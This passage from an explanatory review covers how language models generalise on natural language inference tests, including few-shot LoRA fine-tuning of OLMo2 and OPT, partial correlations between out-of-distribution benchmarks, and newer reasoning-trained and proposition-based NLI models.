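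Stronger models can disregard whether a conclusion is believable when a task is explicitly about logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored models' answers against two answer keys, one for whether an argument was valid and one for whether its conclusion was believable. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% on validity and only about 52% on believability, so it was evidently following the logic. The models averaged 81.7% on validity, and the weakest scored nearly 48 percentage points below the best.

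Familiarity therefore need not be an obstacle for language models. But syllogisms have a fixed form that makes it clear what to ignore, whereas SNLI and MNLI require ordinary judgements that draw on knowledge of the world. A model has to distinguish knowledge that helps to interpret the premise from knowledge that supports the hypothesis regardless of the premise.

### Tuning on 128 examples

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several sizes of two open model families, OPT from Meta and OLMo2 from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained each model on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on that corpus and seven other datasets. Every test had two possible answers, so chance accuracy was 50%.

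Two features of the training kept the changes small. The first was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained table of weights *W* fixed and learns two thin tables whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. A *B* with eight columns and an *A* with eight rows have 65,536 weights together, or 0.4% as many. The second method was pattern-based fine-tuning, in which the model answers with a word through its existing word-prediction layer. BERT and RoBERTa instead received a new classifier with random initial weights.

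The table gives average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family. SciTail draws on science questions, PAWS is the paraphrase test, and the answers in WNLI depend on what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | OLMo2 32B, tuned on SNLI | OPT 30B, tuned on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, tuned on MNLI | OPT 30B, tuned on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 98.0% | 96.1% | 81.8% | 86.8% |
| MNLI | 84.1% | 86.0% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
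| RTE | 70.9% | 70.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| HANS | 66.7% | 58.8% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| ANLI | 65.4% | 53.0% | 68.3% | 53.0% |
| PAWS | 69.6% | 49.7% | 66.9% | 48.6% |
| SciTail | 60.7% | 76.8% | 53.7% | 74.7% |
| WNLI | 73.9% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 50.7% |

After tuning on only 128 SNLI examples, OLMo2 32B still shows the familiar gap between SNLI and other tests. It scores 98.0% on new SNLI pairs, but about 31 points lower on HANS and 33 points lower on ANLI. The model can hardly have learned all of SNLI's weaker clues from so few pairs, so some of the gap must come from pretraining and from the greater difficulty of the other tests. Its SNLI score is not directly comparable with RoBERTa-large's 93.1%, because RoBERTa-large was tested on the harder version with three labels.

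On HANS, OLMo2 does worse than the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which averaged 75.9%. The small training set may explain this. Tu and colleagues counted 727 exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, so a random sample of 128 pairs would contain only 0.2 of them on average. Light fine-tuning therefore gives a model few chances to learn a corpus's clues, but also few to learn the exceptions to a shortcut it already favours.

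Some of these averages combine runs with very different scores. After tuning on MNLI, OLMo2 32B's score on SNLI had a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Two runs at about 96% and one close to chance would produce that figure. After tuning on SNLI, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points on SNLI but still 5.1 on MNLI.

Larger models did not always score higher. After tuning on SNLI, OLMo2 13B scored lower than OLMo2 7B on every test, including SNLI itself, where it reached 80.4% compared with 90.6% for the 7B model.

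### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

The choice of test can reverse a comparison of how well two models generalise. After tuning on SNLI, OLMo2 32B beats OPT 30B by 20 points on PAWS but trails it by 16 on SciTail.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether scores on different tests rise and fall together during training. Most scores improve as a model learns the basic task, so a simple correlation would be misleading. They instead calculated *partial correlations*, which remove the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy predicts.

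For each saved version *t* of a model, let *x*ₜ be its in-distribution accuracy and *s*ₜ its accuracy on another test. The researchers fitted a curve *f* that predicts *s* from *x*, then took the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

*e*ₜ = *s*ₜ − *f*(*x*ₜ).

A positive difference means this version did better on the test than expected from its in-distribution accuracy. The partial correlation between two tests is the ordinary correlation between their differences.

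Here is the calculation for four saved versions, with invented scores and a straight line for *f*.

| SNLI | HANS | HANS predicted | Difference | ANLI | ANLI predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 52% | +1 | 49% | 50% | −1 |
| 70% | 53% | 54% | −1 | 55% | 54% | +1 |
| 80% | 55% | 56% | −1 | 59% | 58% | +1 |
| 90% | 59% | 58% | +1 | 61% | 62% | −1 |

HANS and ANLI scores have a correlation of 0.80, but only because both rise with SNLI accuracy. When SNLI accuracy is controlled for, the partial correlation is −1, and models that score higher on HANS than their SNLI accuracy predicts score lower than predicted on ANLI. The 0.80 correlation is therefore not evidence that HANS and ANLI measure a common skill beyond what SNLI accuracy already captures.

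In the real data, some pairs of tests had strong positive partial correlations and others had negative ones. The same two tests could be positively related in one model and negatively in another. The relationships did not become stronger in larger models, and tuning on MNLI instead of SNLI made no substantial difference. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that the relationship between two tests depends on the model and training data, and that researchers should use several out-of-distribution tests.

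This finding applies to versions of a model within training runs. The method deliberately removes general improvement, so a much stronger model could still improve on most tests. Some weak correlations may also be due to chance, because each comparison uses three runs and the differences between saved versions can be small. The large reversals between OPT and OLMo2 do not depend on the correlations, and they also support the advice to use several tests.

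Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out contamination. Two detection methods were inconclusive in most cases, although the results suggest that the models had not simply memorised the test sets.

### Whether fine-tuned models have become more robust

Boglioni et al. cite two studies, Mosbach et al. (2023) and Yang et al. (2024), that used pattern-based fine-tuning and found strong out-of-distribution results from language models. Kumar et al. had earlier found that starting fine-tuning with a random classifier can distort what a model learned in pretraining and harm generalisation. The failures of models like BERT may therefore depend partly on how researchers fine-tuned them.

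Mosbach and colleagues also found that generalisation could change greatly during training. Boglioni and colleagues saw the same instability in OPT but not in OLMo2. OPT's scores on other tests rose and fell unpredictably, so a good result from one saved version is weak evidence that its training reliably produces a robust model.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2024), Gupta and colleagues examined which out-of-distribution tests still challenge fine-tuned models, and expressed doubts about progress. The results from Boglioni and colleagues partly support both optimism and doubt, because each test had at least one model that did well on it, but every model did poorly on at least one test.

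Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, is more sceptical and argues that language models' accuracy on NLI falls quickly outside the domain of their training data and that they rely on pattern recognition more than on reasoning. Much of the evidence comes from BERT. The newest NLI study in the review dates from 2024 and uses pairs from computer science papers. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an F1 of 77.2 in that study, and lost only about two points when the test came from a different subfield. Llama 2, prompted with three examples, reached 51.8, while human experts reached 89.3. These results are for older models and don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

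A newer approach trains models to reason before they answer. In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The model writes several explanations and answers for the same pair, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This means no one has to write explanations for the model to learn from. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which the researchers expect to discourage it from guessing from clues without reasoning.

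Miralles-González and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model beat the best published results on seven of 11 adversarial test sets. They could not reproduce those published results, and their model beat their own replications, which scored much lower, on all 11. They used ANLI for training as well as testing, so the gains on ANLI are not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. They also tested on HANS and Kaushik and colleagues' edited pairs, which are better suited to measuring it.

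Ordinary fine-tuning still contributes much of a very small model's accuracy on these tests. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a base model with 0.8 billion weights. The model was at chance on both SNLI and ANLI before fine-tuning, and scored 91.6% on SNLI after full fine-tuning on that dataset. After further training that included ANLI, it scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three ANLI rounds. These are single runs, but they repeat the older pattern of high accuracy on SNLI and much lower accuracy on the later rounds of ANLI.

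Boufouss and colleagues then trained the same model on simplified facts instead of sentences. A program reduced each sentence to short statements using a fixed vocabulary of 28 relations, such as "girl, at location, park". This discards much of the meaning, including the difference between "in 1953" and "since 1953". The model averaged 89.7% on SNLI, only 1.9 points less than with the original sentences, but lost between 9 and 14 points on ANLI. The discarded details are evidently needed for many ANLI pairs but not for most SNLI pairs.
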